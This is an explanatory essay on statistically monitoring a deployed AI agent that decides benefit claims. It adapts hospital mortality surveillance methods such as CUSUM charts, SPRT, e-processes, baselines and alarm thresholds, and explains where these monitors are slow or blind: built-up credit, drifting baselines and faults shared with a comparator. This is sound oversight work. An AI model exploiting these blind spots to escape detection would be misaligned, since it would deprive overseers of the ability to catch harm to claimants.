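Another method assumes that each unit has its own true rate, and that these rates vary around the average with a variance of τ² (tau squared). It adds τ² to the variance due to chance. The variance due to chance shrinks as the number of cases grows, but τ² doesn't, so adding it widens the limits proportionally more for large units than for small ones. Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied both methods to deaths after emergency admission in the third quarter of 2006. Adding variance gave tighter limits than multiplying it for trusts with fewer than about 300 expected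 deaths. Mid Staffordshire, the trust that ran Stafford Hospital, was outside the limits only when they added it. They generally recommend adding, which usually fits the data better.

An operator with a single deployment can't compare offices, but it can make the same calculation with weekly counts from a period when it has good reason to trust the agent. If the agent was already doing harm in some of those weeks, the estimate will be too high.

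### What a wider allowance hides

Widening the limits reduces false alarms whether or not the extra variation has a harmless cause. For a hospital of median size in Pavlou and colleagues' data, the model would predict roughly 43 deaths over three years. With limits that normally contain 95% of results, the hospital would stand out at about 13 deaths above the prediction if chance were the only source of variation, and at about 27 above it once the limits were widened.

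Significance describes the same trade-off for English hospitals as a whole. In figures from 2012, deaths at 34 trusts exceeded limits that allowed only for chance, but deaths at only 10 exceeded limits that also allowed for overdispersion. The NHS uses the wider limits, and so implicitly accepts that similar patients will have different chances of survival at different trusts. According to the article, hospitals probably would not have taken a longer list seriously. If so, that is a reason to investigate fewer trusts, but it isn't evidence that the other 24 were fine.

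Intensive care units can differ in mortality even when their results stay within wide control limits. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'* (Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues, 2026) analysed 759,498 admissions to 88 Dutch units over 11 years. For patients with the same measured risk in different units, the median ratio of the higher odds of death to the lower was 1.21. Excluding every yearly result outside the widest limits reduced the ratio only to 1.20, because just 12 of the 877 results were outside them. At that ratio, a patient with a 12% risk of death in one unit would have about a 14% risk in the other.

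Some units had high death rates year after year without ever crossing the wide limits. Termorshuizen and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove poor care, since their risk model leaves out facts such as the location and extent of a stroke. But differences that persist for years are hard to attribute to chance and need an explanation.

When monitoring an AI agent, it makes sense to look for the missing risk factor before widening the limits. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* recommends this order and treats statistical correction as a last resort. The missing factor needn't be a direct cause. If data on seat belt use are missing, for example, data on another kind of risky behaviour may work instead. The agency might find that the offices with high error rates receive more handwritten forms, which it could record and adjust for, or it might find the broken scanner.

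### Past performance or present company

The choice of past cases determines what counts as normal. Steiner and colleagues used a fixed baseline, the centre's results from 1992 and 1993, which included 143 deaths. A count of that size has a margin of error of about 16% either way, which carries over into every later expected number. If the agency's auditors found one error per working day, they would need 143 working days to build an equally precise baseline.

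A fixed baseline from the agent's own record also includes any harm the agent was doing from the start. To detect that harm, the agency needs an outside standard, such as its caseworkers' error rate before it deployed the agent.

Fixed baselines also go out of date. If a clearer form halves the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, the agent's error rate on the new form could double before it returned to the old baseline. Steiner and colleagues therefore run a second chart to detect improvement, and recommend estimating the baseline again when that chart crosses its limit.

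A moving baseline is regularly refit to recent data. Each of the NHS's mortality models uses three years of data, and the agency could refit its own model every month. The estimate would then reflect new forms and rules, but if harm rose slightly each month, the expected number of bad outcomes would rise too, and the comparison could miss the harm.

A baseline from a short period can also mislead because that period may have been unusually good or bad. Spiegelhalter and colleagues give the example of MRSA infections at Taunton and Somerset NHS Trust. The trust had 37 cases in one year and 23 in the next, and the government based the trust's targets on the second year. The trust had 40, 41 and 38 cases in the following three years and missed its target each time. The second year had probably been lucky, and unusual results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones (regression to the mean).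 A baseline should therefore cover several periods.

A concurrent comparison compares each unit, such as an office, with others during the same period. If a change in the law makes every claim harder, all the offices' error rates rise together and none stands out. For the same reason, this comparison can't detect harm that affects every office equally, and it is especially weak when all the offices use copies of one agent. If there are only a few offices, each should also be compared with the average of the others, because a bad office raises any average that includes it.

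An operator can estimate how many bad outcomes to expect from both past outcomes and current outcomes elsewhere. When Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied CUSUMs to stroke deaths at Mid Staffordshire, a comparison with the trust's own past and one with other trusts would each have given a first warning in the third quarter of 2007.

Every baseline also depends on past cases resembling the present ones. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for AI systems that can adjust for some differences between them. In a simulated example, an AI system predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from a patient's age. If the patients become somewhat younger, the monitor gives more weight to past cases of similar ages and doesn't raise an alarm. It raises an alarm if patients of the same age start to have different outcomes, or if the new patients are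 so much older than those in the past data that reweighting no longer works. A separate test of the patients' ages alone helps to distinguish these situations.

### Random assignment to a comparator

The agency can avoid much of this estimation by sending a randomly chosen share of claims to a comparator, such as a team of caseworkers. The two groups of claims will then differ only by chance in the claimants' language, the state of the payroll records and every other characteristic of the incoming claims, including those nobody has thought to measure. If the agent's group has more errors than chance explains, the difference comes from how the claims were handled or how the errors were counted.

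This takes more audits, because the agency now has to estimate two error rates. If the agent errs in 2% of claims and the caseworkers in 1%, the agency needs about 2,300 audited claims from each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. That is 46 days of audits, compared with 12 if the agency already knew the right baseline was 1%.

The draw must happen before anyone reads the claim, and staff must not be able to swap claims afterwards. Each claim must also count toward its original group, even if the agent hands it to a caseworker.

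Even with a perfect draw, comparing the two groups can't reveal a fault that the agent and the comparator share. If the caseworkers read the same cut-off scans as the agent, both groups will have more errors and the difference between them may stay at zero. An older version of the same model is a particularly poor comparator for this reason, and a model from another company may also make many of the same mistakes. The agency should also compare both groups with a fixed baseline, which would show if both were getting worse.

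The comparison also fails if the two groups get different follow-up. Claimants might phone a caseworker whose name is on the letter and have a mistake corrected before an auditor sees it, while the agent's mistakes remain uncorrected. The caseworkers would then appear more accurate than they were. Auditors should check the original decisions in both groups after the same interval, without knowing whether a caseworker or the agent made them.

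## Adding up the evidence case by case

The agency now has 100 audited decisions a day and an expected risk of error for each. It could use an ordinary significance test to check whether the number of errors so far is too high. At the usual 5% level, a normal agent would fail by chance one time in twenty, provided the agency tests only once, on a number of cases chosen beforehand. But an agency that gets results every day will want to test every day, which raises the chance of a false alarm.

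Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated 10,000 series of 200 fair coin flips and tested each series for bias after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 flips. In 16.5% of the series, at least one of the five tests wrongly found a bias. The statistician Klim McPherson showed in 1974 that ten tests raise the false positive rate from 5% to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues point out in *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates* (2004) that a false alarm is certain if the tests never stop. The running total of errors drifts above and below the expected number by chance, and its distance from that number will eventually exceed any fixed multiple of its ordinary spread.

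McPherson also found that running ten tests at a stricter level of 1.07% keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. This correction suits a clinical trial, which has a planned end and a planned number of tests. The agency has neither, because it intends to monitor its agent for as long as the agent is in use.

### The weight of one case

A better method starts by asking how strongly a single outcome favours one explanation over another. The first explanation is that the agent is working normally, so a claim with expected risk p has probability p of a wrong decision. The second is that something has multiplied the odds of error by R, the odds ratio. The odds are then Rp / (1 − p), which corresponds to a probability of

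q = Rp / (1 − p + Rp)

If the decision turns out wrong, the second explanation gave that outcome a probability of q and the first gave it p. The ratio q / p is the likelihood ratio. If the decision turns out right, the ratio is (1 − q) / (1 − p). When the cases are independent, the ratios for successive cases multiply, so their logarithms add. The weight W of each case is therefore:

- for a bad outcome, log[R / (1 − p + Rp)]
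- for a good outcome, log[1 / (1 − p + Rp)]

These are natural logarithms. Steiner and colleagues used the same weights for heart patients, with R = 2. Their model gives a patient in the lowest risk group a 2.46% risk of death, so a death adds log(2 / 1.0246) = 0.669 and a survival subtracts 0.024. These match the scores in their paper, 0.67 and −0.024. For a patient with a Parsonnet score of 50, whose risk is about 54%, a death adds only 0.26 and a survival subtracts 0.43.

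For a benefit claim with p = 1% and R = 2, the raised probability is 1.98%. A wrong decision adds log(2 / 1.01) = 0.683 to the total and a right one subtracts 0.00995, so it takes about 69 right decisions to cancel one wrong one. With 100 audits a day, the total falls by an average of 0.30 a day in normal work and rises by an average of 0.38 a day if the odds of error double.

With risks this low, the adjustment for difficulty works mainly through right decisions. An error adds almost the same amount whether the claim is simple (0.691 at a 0.2% risk) or complicated (0.671 at a 2.2% risk). But a right decision subtracts 0.0020 for the simple claim and 0.0218 for the complicated one, about eleven times as much. If the auditors see more complicated claims, the total will include more errors, and the larger subtractions for right decisions will offset them.

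The agency has to choose R before monitoring starts. Steiner and colleagues compare this choice to deciding for a clinical trial the smallest effect that would matter to patients.

### Wald's test and its two boundaries

The statistician Abraham Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out a test that uses such a running total, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). After each case the user has three options, which Lauritzen (2004), in *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, lists as accepting the normal explanation, rejecting it, or waiting for another case. The choice depends on two boundaries:

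upper boundary = log[(1 − β) / α]

lower boundary = log[β / (1 − α)]

Here α is the probability of deciding that the odds have risen when they haven't, and β is the probability of deciding that they are normal when they have risen. If the agency accepts an α of 1% and a β of 10%, the boundaries are about 4.5 and −2.3. A total of 4.5 means the outcomes so far are 90 times as probable with doubled odds as with normal ones.

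The SPRT needs the fewest cases on average of any test with error probabilities no larger than these. The agency would need about 740 audits on average to reach a decision if the agent were normal, and about 1,100 if the odds of error had doubled. A test with a fixed number of cases and the same error probabilities would need about 2,000.

However, an SPRT ends once the total crosses either boundary. If the agency concludes in the second week that the agent is normal, it has no test running when an update breaks something in the fourth month. This is why Woodall, in *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance*, calls a single SPRT inappropriate for monitoring.

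Simply removing the lower boundary would make things worse. After 200 normal working days, the total would be around −60. If the odds of error then doubled, the total would take about 160 working days just to get back to zero. Medical statisticians call this problem credit, and industrial statisticians call it inertia.

Another option is to restart the test from zero whenever it reaches the lower boundary. This limits the credit, but if harm starts when the total is −2.2, it still takes about six days of evidence to bring the total back to zero. Restarting also changes the meaning of α and β. Woodall notes that a false alarm is certain eventually if the test keeps restarting forever, so α is no longer the probability of a false alarm.

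### Page's floor at zero

Page's CUSUM uses the same weights but never lets the total fall below zero:

X_t = max(0, X_(t−1) + W_t)

X_t is the value after case t, and X_0 is 0. An alarm occurs when X_t reaches a threshold, h. The table shows X_t over a short run of audits at p = 1% and R = 2, next to a plain total with no floor.

| Next audited decisions | Change | CUSUM | Plain total |
|---|---|---|---|
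| 100 right | −0.995 | 0 | −0.995 |
| 1 wrong | +0.683 | 0.683 | −0.312 |
| 30 right | −0.299 | 0.385 | −0.610 |
| 1 wrong | +0.683 | 1.068 | 0.073 |
| 20 right | −0.199 | 0.869 | −0.126 |
| 1 wrong | +0.683 | 1.552 | 0.557 |
| 160 right | −1.592 | 0 | −1.035 |

The CUSUM cannot fall below zero, so it is still at zero after the first 100 right decisions, when the cluster of three errors begins. It peaks at 1.552, which means that the outcomes since the cluster began are 4.7 times as probable if the odds of an error have doubled as they are if the odds are normal. This is weak evidence, and the next 160 right decisions bring the CUSUM back to zero.

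If every 50th decision were wrong, each cycle of 50 decisions would add about 0.2 to the CUSUM. It would reach 4.5 at the 21st error, during the eleventh working day. If only every 100th decision were wrong, the CUSUM would return to zero before each new error.

The floor also solves the problem that nobody knows when harm will start. The CUSUM always equals the largest total over any unbroken run of cases ending with the latest one, or zero if every such total is negative. The agency is in effect testing every possible start date at once, and discarding the cases before the date that gives the strongest evidence of harm. Woodall describes this as giving equal weight to a random number of the most recent cases.

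In exchange, the agency can no longer conclude that the agent is normal, as it could with the SPRT. A CUSUM at zero means only that the recent cases contain no evidence of a rise. A CUSUM that runs long enough will raise an alarm even if nothing changes, so a higher threshold can make false alarms rarer but can't eliminate them.

Woodall treats the CUSUM as a restarting SPRT with its lower boundary at zero. In *An overview of risk-adjusted charts*, Grigg and Farewell (2004) found the CUSUM the least efficient of the restarting SPRTs by average run length, but they doubt that this is a sensible way to compare them. One likely reason is that a run length counted from a fresh start omits the delay caused by any credit the chart has built up before harm begins.

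### What other charts detect best

A Shewhart chart works best for detecting a large, sudden rise in errors. The agency could raise an alarm on any day when the auditors find five or more errors in 100 decisions. A normal agent would trigger this alarm about once in 290 working days. If the odds of error doubled, the alarm would take about 20 days on average. A CUSUM with a threshold of 4.5 would detect the same change in about 10 days, with slightly fewer false alarms.

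The Shewhart chart's disadvantage shrinks for larger rises, but it may still be slower than the CUSUM. If the error rate jumped to 10%, the agency would probably see five errors on the first day, but the CUSUM would typically reach its threshold after about 80 audits, before the day's results were complete. Grigg and Farewell also found the Shewhart chart less efficient than the CUSUM, even for large changes. The Shewhart chart's main advantages are that it is easy to understand and shows which day was bad.

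An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart is useful for seeing the current error rate. Each day the agency could add 5% of the day's error count to 95% of the previous average. If errors rose from one a day to two, the average would reach about 1.5 after 14 working days. A manager can read that number more easily than a sum of logarithms. But older results fade only gradually, so a rise that follows a few lucky weeks will take longer to show. Woodall found EWMA charts very rare in health care, although Cook, Coory and Webster apply them to risk-adjusted hospital results in *Exponentially weighted moving average charts to compare observed and expected values*.

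An observed-minus-expected plot shows how much harm has accumulated. Each bad outcome adds 1 − p and each good one subtracts p, where p is the predicted probability of a bad outcome, so a height of 12 means 12 more bad outcomes than expected. Surgeons know versions of it as the VLAD and the CRAM chart, which usually plot expected minus observed deaths, as lives saved. Cordier, Prieur and Duclos proposed a new version for surgeons in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (2025).

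A slope on the plot can be hard to interpret, because after 200 normal days luck alone would commonly leave the agency's plot 14 errors above or below zero. *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate*, which introduced the CRAM chart, dealt with this by comparing recent patients with all earlier ones. The recent group was always large enough to have 16 expected deaths, and the comparison used a 1% significance level. Across 3,983 heart operations, there were 26% fewer deaths than the Parsonnet score predicted. Even so, the chart crossed its limit for worsening results at operations 1,651 and 2,189, because the hospital was then doing worse than before. The chart repeated this comparison after every operation without adjusting for the repetition, so the 1% level isn't the probability of a false alarm. Steiner and colleagues add that the chart, like any method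 with a moving baseline, could miss a gradual deterioration.

Steiner and colleagues also tested observed-minus-expected weights in a CUSUM against likelihood weights, setting both versions to give a false alarm once in 9,600 operations on average. When the odds of death doubled, the CUSUM with likelihood weights took 215 operations on average to raise an alarm, and the one with observed-minus-expected weights took 485. When the odds of death are normal, likelihood weights tend to bring the total down towards zero, but observed-minus-expected weights average zero. The total therefore rises by chance more often with observed-minus-expected weights, and the CUSUM needs a higher threshold to keep false alarms equally rare.

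Woodall suggests a sensible combination, in which staff look at the observed-minus-expected plot while a CUSUM runs in the background and triggers any alarm.

### Seven tests of one transplant programme

St George's Hospital in London suspended heart transplants in September 2000 because of concern about rising deaths. Newspapers reported that eight of the last ten patients had died, more than five times the national rate. Poloniecki and colleagues then applied seven tests to all 371 transplants since the programme began in 1986. Within 30 days of their transplants, 79 patients (21%) had died, compared with a benchmark of 15%.

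| Test | First alarm, at operation | Still positive at the end? | Chance of a false alarm during the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average death rate differs from 15% | 16 | Yes | 17% |
| Average death rate is above 20% | 19 | No | 28% |
| Eight deaths in ten operations | 230 | No | 0.2% |
| Five deaths in a row | 230 | No | 2.3% |
| SPRT, 20% against 15% | 56 | Yes | 5% |
| CUSUM (an older, graphical form) | 57 | Yes | 11% |
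| CRAM chart | 104, for an improvement | No | 25% |

The tests disagree partly because they detect different things. The tests of average rates, the SPRT and the CUSUM all first raised an alarm in the programme's early years, which included eight deaths in 16 operations in 1988. The CRAM chart compares the hospital with its own past, so it showed an improvement after that bad start. The two tests for clusters responded only to a run of five deaths in late 1994. None of these results fits the story of a good programme that suddenly went wrong. By the 30-day measure, five of the last ten patients had died, not eight.

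In the first two rows, each test used a 5% significance level, but testing after every operation raised the chance of a false alarm to 17% and 28%.

No row gives the probability that the hospital's actual concern was a false alarm. Poloniecki and colleagues argue that no method can calculate it, because the worry about a cluster of deaths came before the choice of test. The benchmark was also uncertain, because they could find no agreed national average. Their best estimate for the other British centres was 10.7%, so the 15% benchmark was probably too high, which favoured St George's.

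Risk adjustment makes the later years look worse. Data on risk factors existed for the last 132 patients. Of these, 24 died, about twice as many as their risk factors predicted. There were too few operations to calculate control limits for this comparison.

Poloniecki and colleagues recommend the CRAM chart for future monitoring because a hospital can draw it without an outside benchmark. Woodall replies that a CUSUM doesn't need an outside benchmark either, and considers the case for the CUSUM far more convincing. Woodall's argument is stronger, because a hospital can estimate expected deaths from its own past results, as Steiner and colleagues did, and still have a threshold with a known rate of false alarms.

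### When the size of the rise is unknown

The agency's choice of R = 2 was a guess. With these weights, the total rises on average only if the error rate is above about 1.44%. If the true rate were 1.3%, the agent would be making 30% more errors than usual, but the CUSUM would keep drifting back to zero and might take a very long time to reach its threshold.

One way to avoid guessing is to limit the number of cases. Gombay, Hussein and Steiner (2011), in *Monitoring binary outcomes using risk-adjusted charts*, divide each case's observed-minus-expected difference by its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), and add up the results. They then set a threshold that gives a chosen probability of a false alarm over the whole series. For a year of 25,000 audits and a 5% probability, the agency would raise an alarm if the number of errors ever exceeded the expected number by 31. This works for a rise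 of any size. But a doubled rate would take about six weeks to produce 31 extra errors, and a lucky first half of the year would again count as credit. (Gombay and colleagues also offer a version that allows for a later start.)

Another solution, the e-process, has no fixed end. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains it as a bet against the hypothesis that nothing is wrong. Suppose a bettor starts with £1 and stakes everything on each audit. Each wrong decision by the agent multiplies the money by 1.98 and each right one by 0.990, which are the likelihood ratios for R = 2. If the true error rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 1.98 + 0.99 × 0.990 = 1, so the game is fair. A large gain is therefore evidence that the error rate is higher than 1%.

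In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 5%, however long the game lasts and however often anyone checks the total. If the chance were higher, a plan to stop at £20 would make a profit on average, and the game would not be fair. This limit is Ville's inequality, which Prinster and colleagues use in their monitor for deployed AI systems. In the coin-flip simulation from *Bayes with No Shame*, an e-process with a 5% limit gave false alarms in 3.1% of series, compared with 16.5% for the five ordinary tests.

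*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives the general definition of an e-process. It is a quantity that is never negative and, when nothing is wrong, has an average of at most 1 whenever one stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the results so far. An average of several e-processes is also an e-process, so the bettor can divide the £1 among several values of R.

For example, the agency could put 20p on each of R = 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5. Suppose it then finds 60 errors in 4,000 audits, when it expected 40. A full £1 on R = 1.5 would have grown to about £80, £1 on R = 1.25 to £30, and £1 on R = 2 to £6, while bets on the two highest values would have lost nearly everything. The divided £1 would be worth the average of these five results, about £23, which is enough for an alarm at the 5% limit.

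Dividing the stake delays detection only slightly when the original guess was right. The mixture is always worth at least a fifth as much as a full bet on the best value. If the odds of error had doubled, making up that factor of five would take about four more days of audits. The exact division often matters even less. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares language models using a mixture that gives equal shares to 98 possible rates. Substituting two quite different mixtures changed the number of cases needed by only about 8%.

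An e-process that starts on the first day has the same problem as the plain total. If harm began after 200 normal days, the bettor would have almost nothing left to bet. Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new bettor with £1 at every case. Following whichever bettor is richest gives Page's CUSUM, with multiplication in place of addition. Adding up all the bettors' money gives the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, another classical chart. Mixtures work here too, and *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that each component needs no more computation or memory than an ordinary CUSUM.

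Adding new bettors weakens the guarantee, because with enough of them one will eventually get rich by luck. An alarm at £10,000 now ensures only that false alarms are at least 10,000 cases apart on average. The agency could still limit the chance of ever having a false alarm by giving the bettors initial stakes that add up to no more than £1, but then harm that started later would take longer to detect.

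These methods also apply to numerical outcomes, not only right-or-wrong ones. Shin and colleagues monitored the points margin in the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games from 2010 to 2018, assuming only that no margin would exceed 80 points. They set the threshold so that false alarms would be at least 1,000 games apart on average, and detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team. The agency could monitor the size of each wrong payment in the same way, as long as payments had a known maximum.

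The auditors may also choose which claims to check next based on what they have found. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-processes because the limit on false alarms still holds when claims are chosen this way. If the auditors turn to harder claims, though, the bets must use those claims' higher expected risk.

This method depends on the game being fair, which requires the chance of error in each case, given all the earlier results, to be no higher than the agency assumes. Clustered errors, such as those among claims that share a form, break this condition. At a correlation of 0.05, one error raises the chance of an error in the group's next claim from 1% to about 6%, but the bet still pays out as if the chance were 1%. The bettor's winnings can then grow large even though the overall error rate hasn't changed. To account for clustering, the agency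 can assume a higher chance of error for the remaining claims in a group after the first error, or treat the whole group as one case.

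## Setting the alarm: delay against false alarms

The threshold h of the agency's CUSUM determines how long harm can continue before an alarm and how often staff investigate an agent that is working normally. Chart designers measure both with the average run length, which is the average number of cases before an alarm. They calculate it once for normal performance, when every alarm is false and a long run is better, and once for a specified rise in harm, when the run length is the detection delay and should be short. Steiner and colleagues compare the run length under normal performance to the false positive rate of an ordinary test, and the run length under harm to its power. But they note that there is no equivalent of the conventional 5% level, because the tolerable number of false alarms varies so much between applications.

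### What a higher threshold costs

If the odds of error double, the CUSUM rises by an average of 0.00377 per audited case. Raising the threshold h by one unit then delays the alarm by about 265 cases, so the delay grows roughly in proportion to h.

When the agent is working normally, the total tends to fall, and only bad luck can raise it to the threshold h. A total of h means that the recent outcomes are e^h times as probable if the odds of a bad outcome have doubled as they are if the odds are normal. The larger this ratio, the more rarely chance produces such outcomes, so adding 1 to h multiplies the time between false alarms by about e, or 2.7.

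Wald's approximation puts numbers on this by assuming that the total lands exactly on the threshold. Take the quantity

g(x) = (e^x − 1 − x) / 0.00302

where x is the current CUSUM and 0.00302 is the average fall per case in normal work. This quantity starts at zero. In normal work e^x behaves like the money in a fair bet and doesn't change on average, while −x grows by 0.00302 per case, so g grows by an average of one per case. (The floor at zero makes almost no difference, because g is flat there.) The average number of cases before the CUSUM reaches h is therefore g(h), which is about 28,000 for h = 4.5. If the odds have doubled, the matching formula is (h − 1 + e^(−h)) / 0.00377, or about 930 cases. A more general version covers other rises.

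| True odds ratio | Audited cases to an alarm, h = 4.5 | Extra errors in the audits by then | Audited cases to an alarm, h = 6 | Extra errors in the audits by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 28,000 | none | 131,000 | none |
| 1.2 | 8,000 | 16 | 21,000 | 42 |
| 1.5 | 2,500 | 12 | 4,200 | 21 |
| 2 | 930 | 9 | 1,325 | 13 |

At 100 audits a day and h = 4.5, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 280 working days and detects a doubling of the odds of a wrong decision in about nine working days. By then, the agent has made about 90 extra wrong decisions across all claims, not only the audited tenth. If the odds rise by a fifth instead, it makes about 160 before the alarm. Weaker harm does more damage before the alarm because the delay grows faster than the harm per day shrinks.

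Raising h to 6 makes false alarms almost five times rarer and increases the delay in detecting a doubling by 42%, which is a worthwhile trade. For a rise of a fifth, which is too small to stop the total from drifting down, the change isn't worthwhile because the delay grows from 80 working days to 210.

Retuning the chart to R = 1.2 helps only modestly. With the same interval between false alarms, it would detect a rise of a fifth after about 6,500 cases instead of 8,000, but a doubling after about 1,200 instead of 930.

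All these figures are somewhat low. A single wrong decision adds 0.68 to the total, so the CUSUM usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. At h = 4.5, allowing for this overshoot gives about 36,000 cases between false alarms and about 1,000 to detect a doubling.

### How short the delay can be

A cleverer chart would not escape this trade-off. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, judged charts by their worst case, in which harm starts at the least favourable moment after the least favourable history. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give the lower bound that came out of this work. If the average run length in normal work must be at least γ (gamma), then for large γ no procedure can have a worst-case average delay much below

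log γ / I

Here I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio per case once harm has begun. For the agency's doubled odds, I is 0.00377, which is also the CUSUM's average rise per case. The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* uses this quantity to define how detectable a change is.

By this formula, making false alarms ten times rarer adds at least log 10 / I cases to the delay, or about 610 cases for an odds ratio of 2, 2,200 for 1.5 and 12,400 for 1.2. Going from an odds ratio of 2 to 1.5 halves the excess errors per case but cuts the evidence per case by a factor of about 3.5. The extra damage from weak harm is therefore not specific to the CUSUM.

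The bound describes how delay must grow, but it is a poor guide to the delay itself at the agency's scale. Inserting 28,000 for γ gives about 2,700 cases, nearly three times the CUSUM's delay. The formula becomes accurate only as γ grows without limit and fixed terms become negligible. George Moustakides proved a more useful result in 1986, that the CUSUM has the shortest possible delay by Lorden's criterion at every run length, provided that the cases are independent and the rise is the size the chart assumes.

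There is a similar gap between the guaranteed run length and the calculated one. Halme and Koivunen give e^h as a lower bound on the CUSUM's run length in normal work, which is only 90 cases for h = 4.5. An operator who relied on this bound to guarantee 28,000 cases would set h at 10.2 and take about 2,450 cases to detect a doubling, so it is worth calculating the run length instead.

Both the time between false alarms and the delay before detection also vary widely around their averages. The intervals between false alarms follow a roughly exponential distribution, so even with an average of 280 working days, about one normal agent in seven would set off a false alarm within its first 50. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) ran sequential tests on simulated networks of AI agents, some of them hostile. The median detection delay was 71 steps, but a quarter of detections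 took 177 steps or more.

The delay also depends on when the harm begins. In a simulation by Halme and Koivunen, the CUSUM took longest to detect a change that came at the very start, when its total was zero. Later on, chance has often raised the total a little already, so it has less far to rise before it triggers the alarm. The delays in the table are for the slowest case, a change at the very start.

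### Why a threshold does not transfer

Steiner and colleagues also set h at 4.5 and R at 2 for their heart patients. They would see 9,600 patients between false alarms and need 215 to detect a doubling. Both figures are lower than the agency's because deaths after heart surgery were several times as common as wrong decisions, so each patient provided more evidence. The surgical centre's alarms would still take longer to come, because it did only about 1,000 operations a year. It would have a false alarm about once in nine years and detect a doubling after eleven weeks, with roughly ten more deaths than usual by then. The agency would have a false alarm about once a year and detect a doubling within two weeks.

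So the same threshold, h = 4.5, gives different run lengths for different cases, and each operator has to work out its own. Steiner and colleagues do this by dividing the range from zero to h into small steps. They multiply every score by 60 and round it, which puts the threshold at 270. A survival in the lowest-risk group then moves the chart down one step, and a death moves it up 40. They use the probability of each move to set up linear equations, which they solve for the average number of patients between any starting step and the alarm. The agency could multiply by 100 instead, so that a right decision moves the chart down one step, a wrong one moves it up 68, and the threshold is 450.

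The number of cases between false alarms is sensitive to the baseline error rate. If the agency assumes 1% but the agent's normal rate is 1.1%, false alarms come about every 14,000 cases instead of every 28,000. A baseline estimated from 100 past errors could easily be wrong by 0.1 percentage points.

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) used simulations to show how a CUSUM performs when its baseline is unreliable. The CUSUM monitored models that predict disease, tracking the gap in error rates between simulated patients with commercial insurance and those who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes. The data arrived in windows of 1,200 patients, and from window 20 onwards the simulation made the model miss more and more true cases in the poorer group. The 48 runs covered 16 diseases in each of three randomly generated populations. The alarm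 threshold was a multiple of the ordinary variation in eight baseline windows.

| Threshold, in standard deviations | Changes detected, out of 48 | Average delay when detected, in windows | False alarms | Normal windows per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 1.46 | 59 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 | 2.50 | 27 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 | 2.87 | 11 | 52 |

This is the familiar trade-off between delay and false alarms, and the average delay at the highest threshold understates the problem because it leaves out changes the monitor never detected. But the trade-off appeared only when the three populations were combined. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one population, so the average of one false alarm in 21 windows was not the rate in any of the three. Seven of the eight missed changes came from another population. The population with the noisiest baseline, where changes were already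 hardest to see, received the highest threshold, which made them even harder to detect.

Roy and colleagues recommend no default threshold. They advise choosing a tolerable false alarm rate in advance, calibrating the threshold on normal data from the population where the model will run, and recalibrating when that population changes. Their detection rates depend on the simulated data and are weak evidence about real hospitals. A threshold calibrated for one customer may likewise be wrong for the next, so an operator could easily make a mistake by copying it.

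### A hundred deployments

Suppose the agency's supplier runs 100 such deployments, each with its own CUSUM at h = 4.5 and 100 audits a day. Across the group, a false alarm comes about every three working days. To restore the rate to one in 280 days for the whole group, the supplier would have to raise h to about 9, and the delay in detecting a doubling would grow from 9 working days to 21. The delay only slightly more than doubles while false alarms become a hundred times rarer, because the false-alarm rate falls exponentially as h rises.

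How far to go depends partly on how many alarms are true, and this depends on how common harm is. If the odds of error double in two of the 100 deployments each year, then over 250 working days the supplier would see:

- at h = 4.5, about 88 false alarms and 2 true ones
- at h = 6, about 19 false and 2 true
- at h = 9, about 1 false and 2 true

At the lowest threshold, an investigator would have to work through about 45 alarms to find one real problem. This is because nearly all the deployments are normal and each of those can raise a false alarm, not because the charts have become worse.

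The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false. Spiegelhalter and colleagues give the example of HealthGrades, an American company that rates hospitals. It gave one star to hospitals significantly worse than expected and five stars to those significantly better. Its limits would put 5% of ordinary hospitals in each group by chance, and it reported 10% to 15% in each. Between a third and a half of the hospitals it singled out were therefore probably ordinary.

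The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a common way to limit this share. It ranks the units by p-value, the probability that a normal unit would look at least as bad by chance. With 100 deployments and a 10% limit, if only one deployment looks suspicious, the procedure flags it when its p-value is below 0.001. If five look suspicious, it flags all five when the largest of their p-values is below 0.005. This looser threshold suits copies of one model, because a fault in the model may raise the error rate slightly in many deployments at once.

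The procedure was designed for a fixed set of tests, but monitoring goes on indefinitely. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, proved that any monitor with a finite average run length has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100%. Even if no deployment ever goes wrong, an alarm will eventually come, and if the supplier reports its results at that moment, every alarm in the report is false. A longer average wait for the first alarm doesn't change this.

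Their alternative, error over patience, lets the permitted error grow with the expected length of monitoring. If the supplier tolerates a false discovery rate of 10% in a report it expects to make within 250 working days, the limit is 0.1 / 250, or one in 2,500 per day. Under this limit, if nothing ever goes wrong, the first false alarm anywhere in the group must take at least 2,500 working days (ten years) on average.

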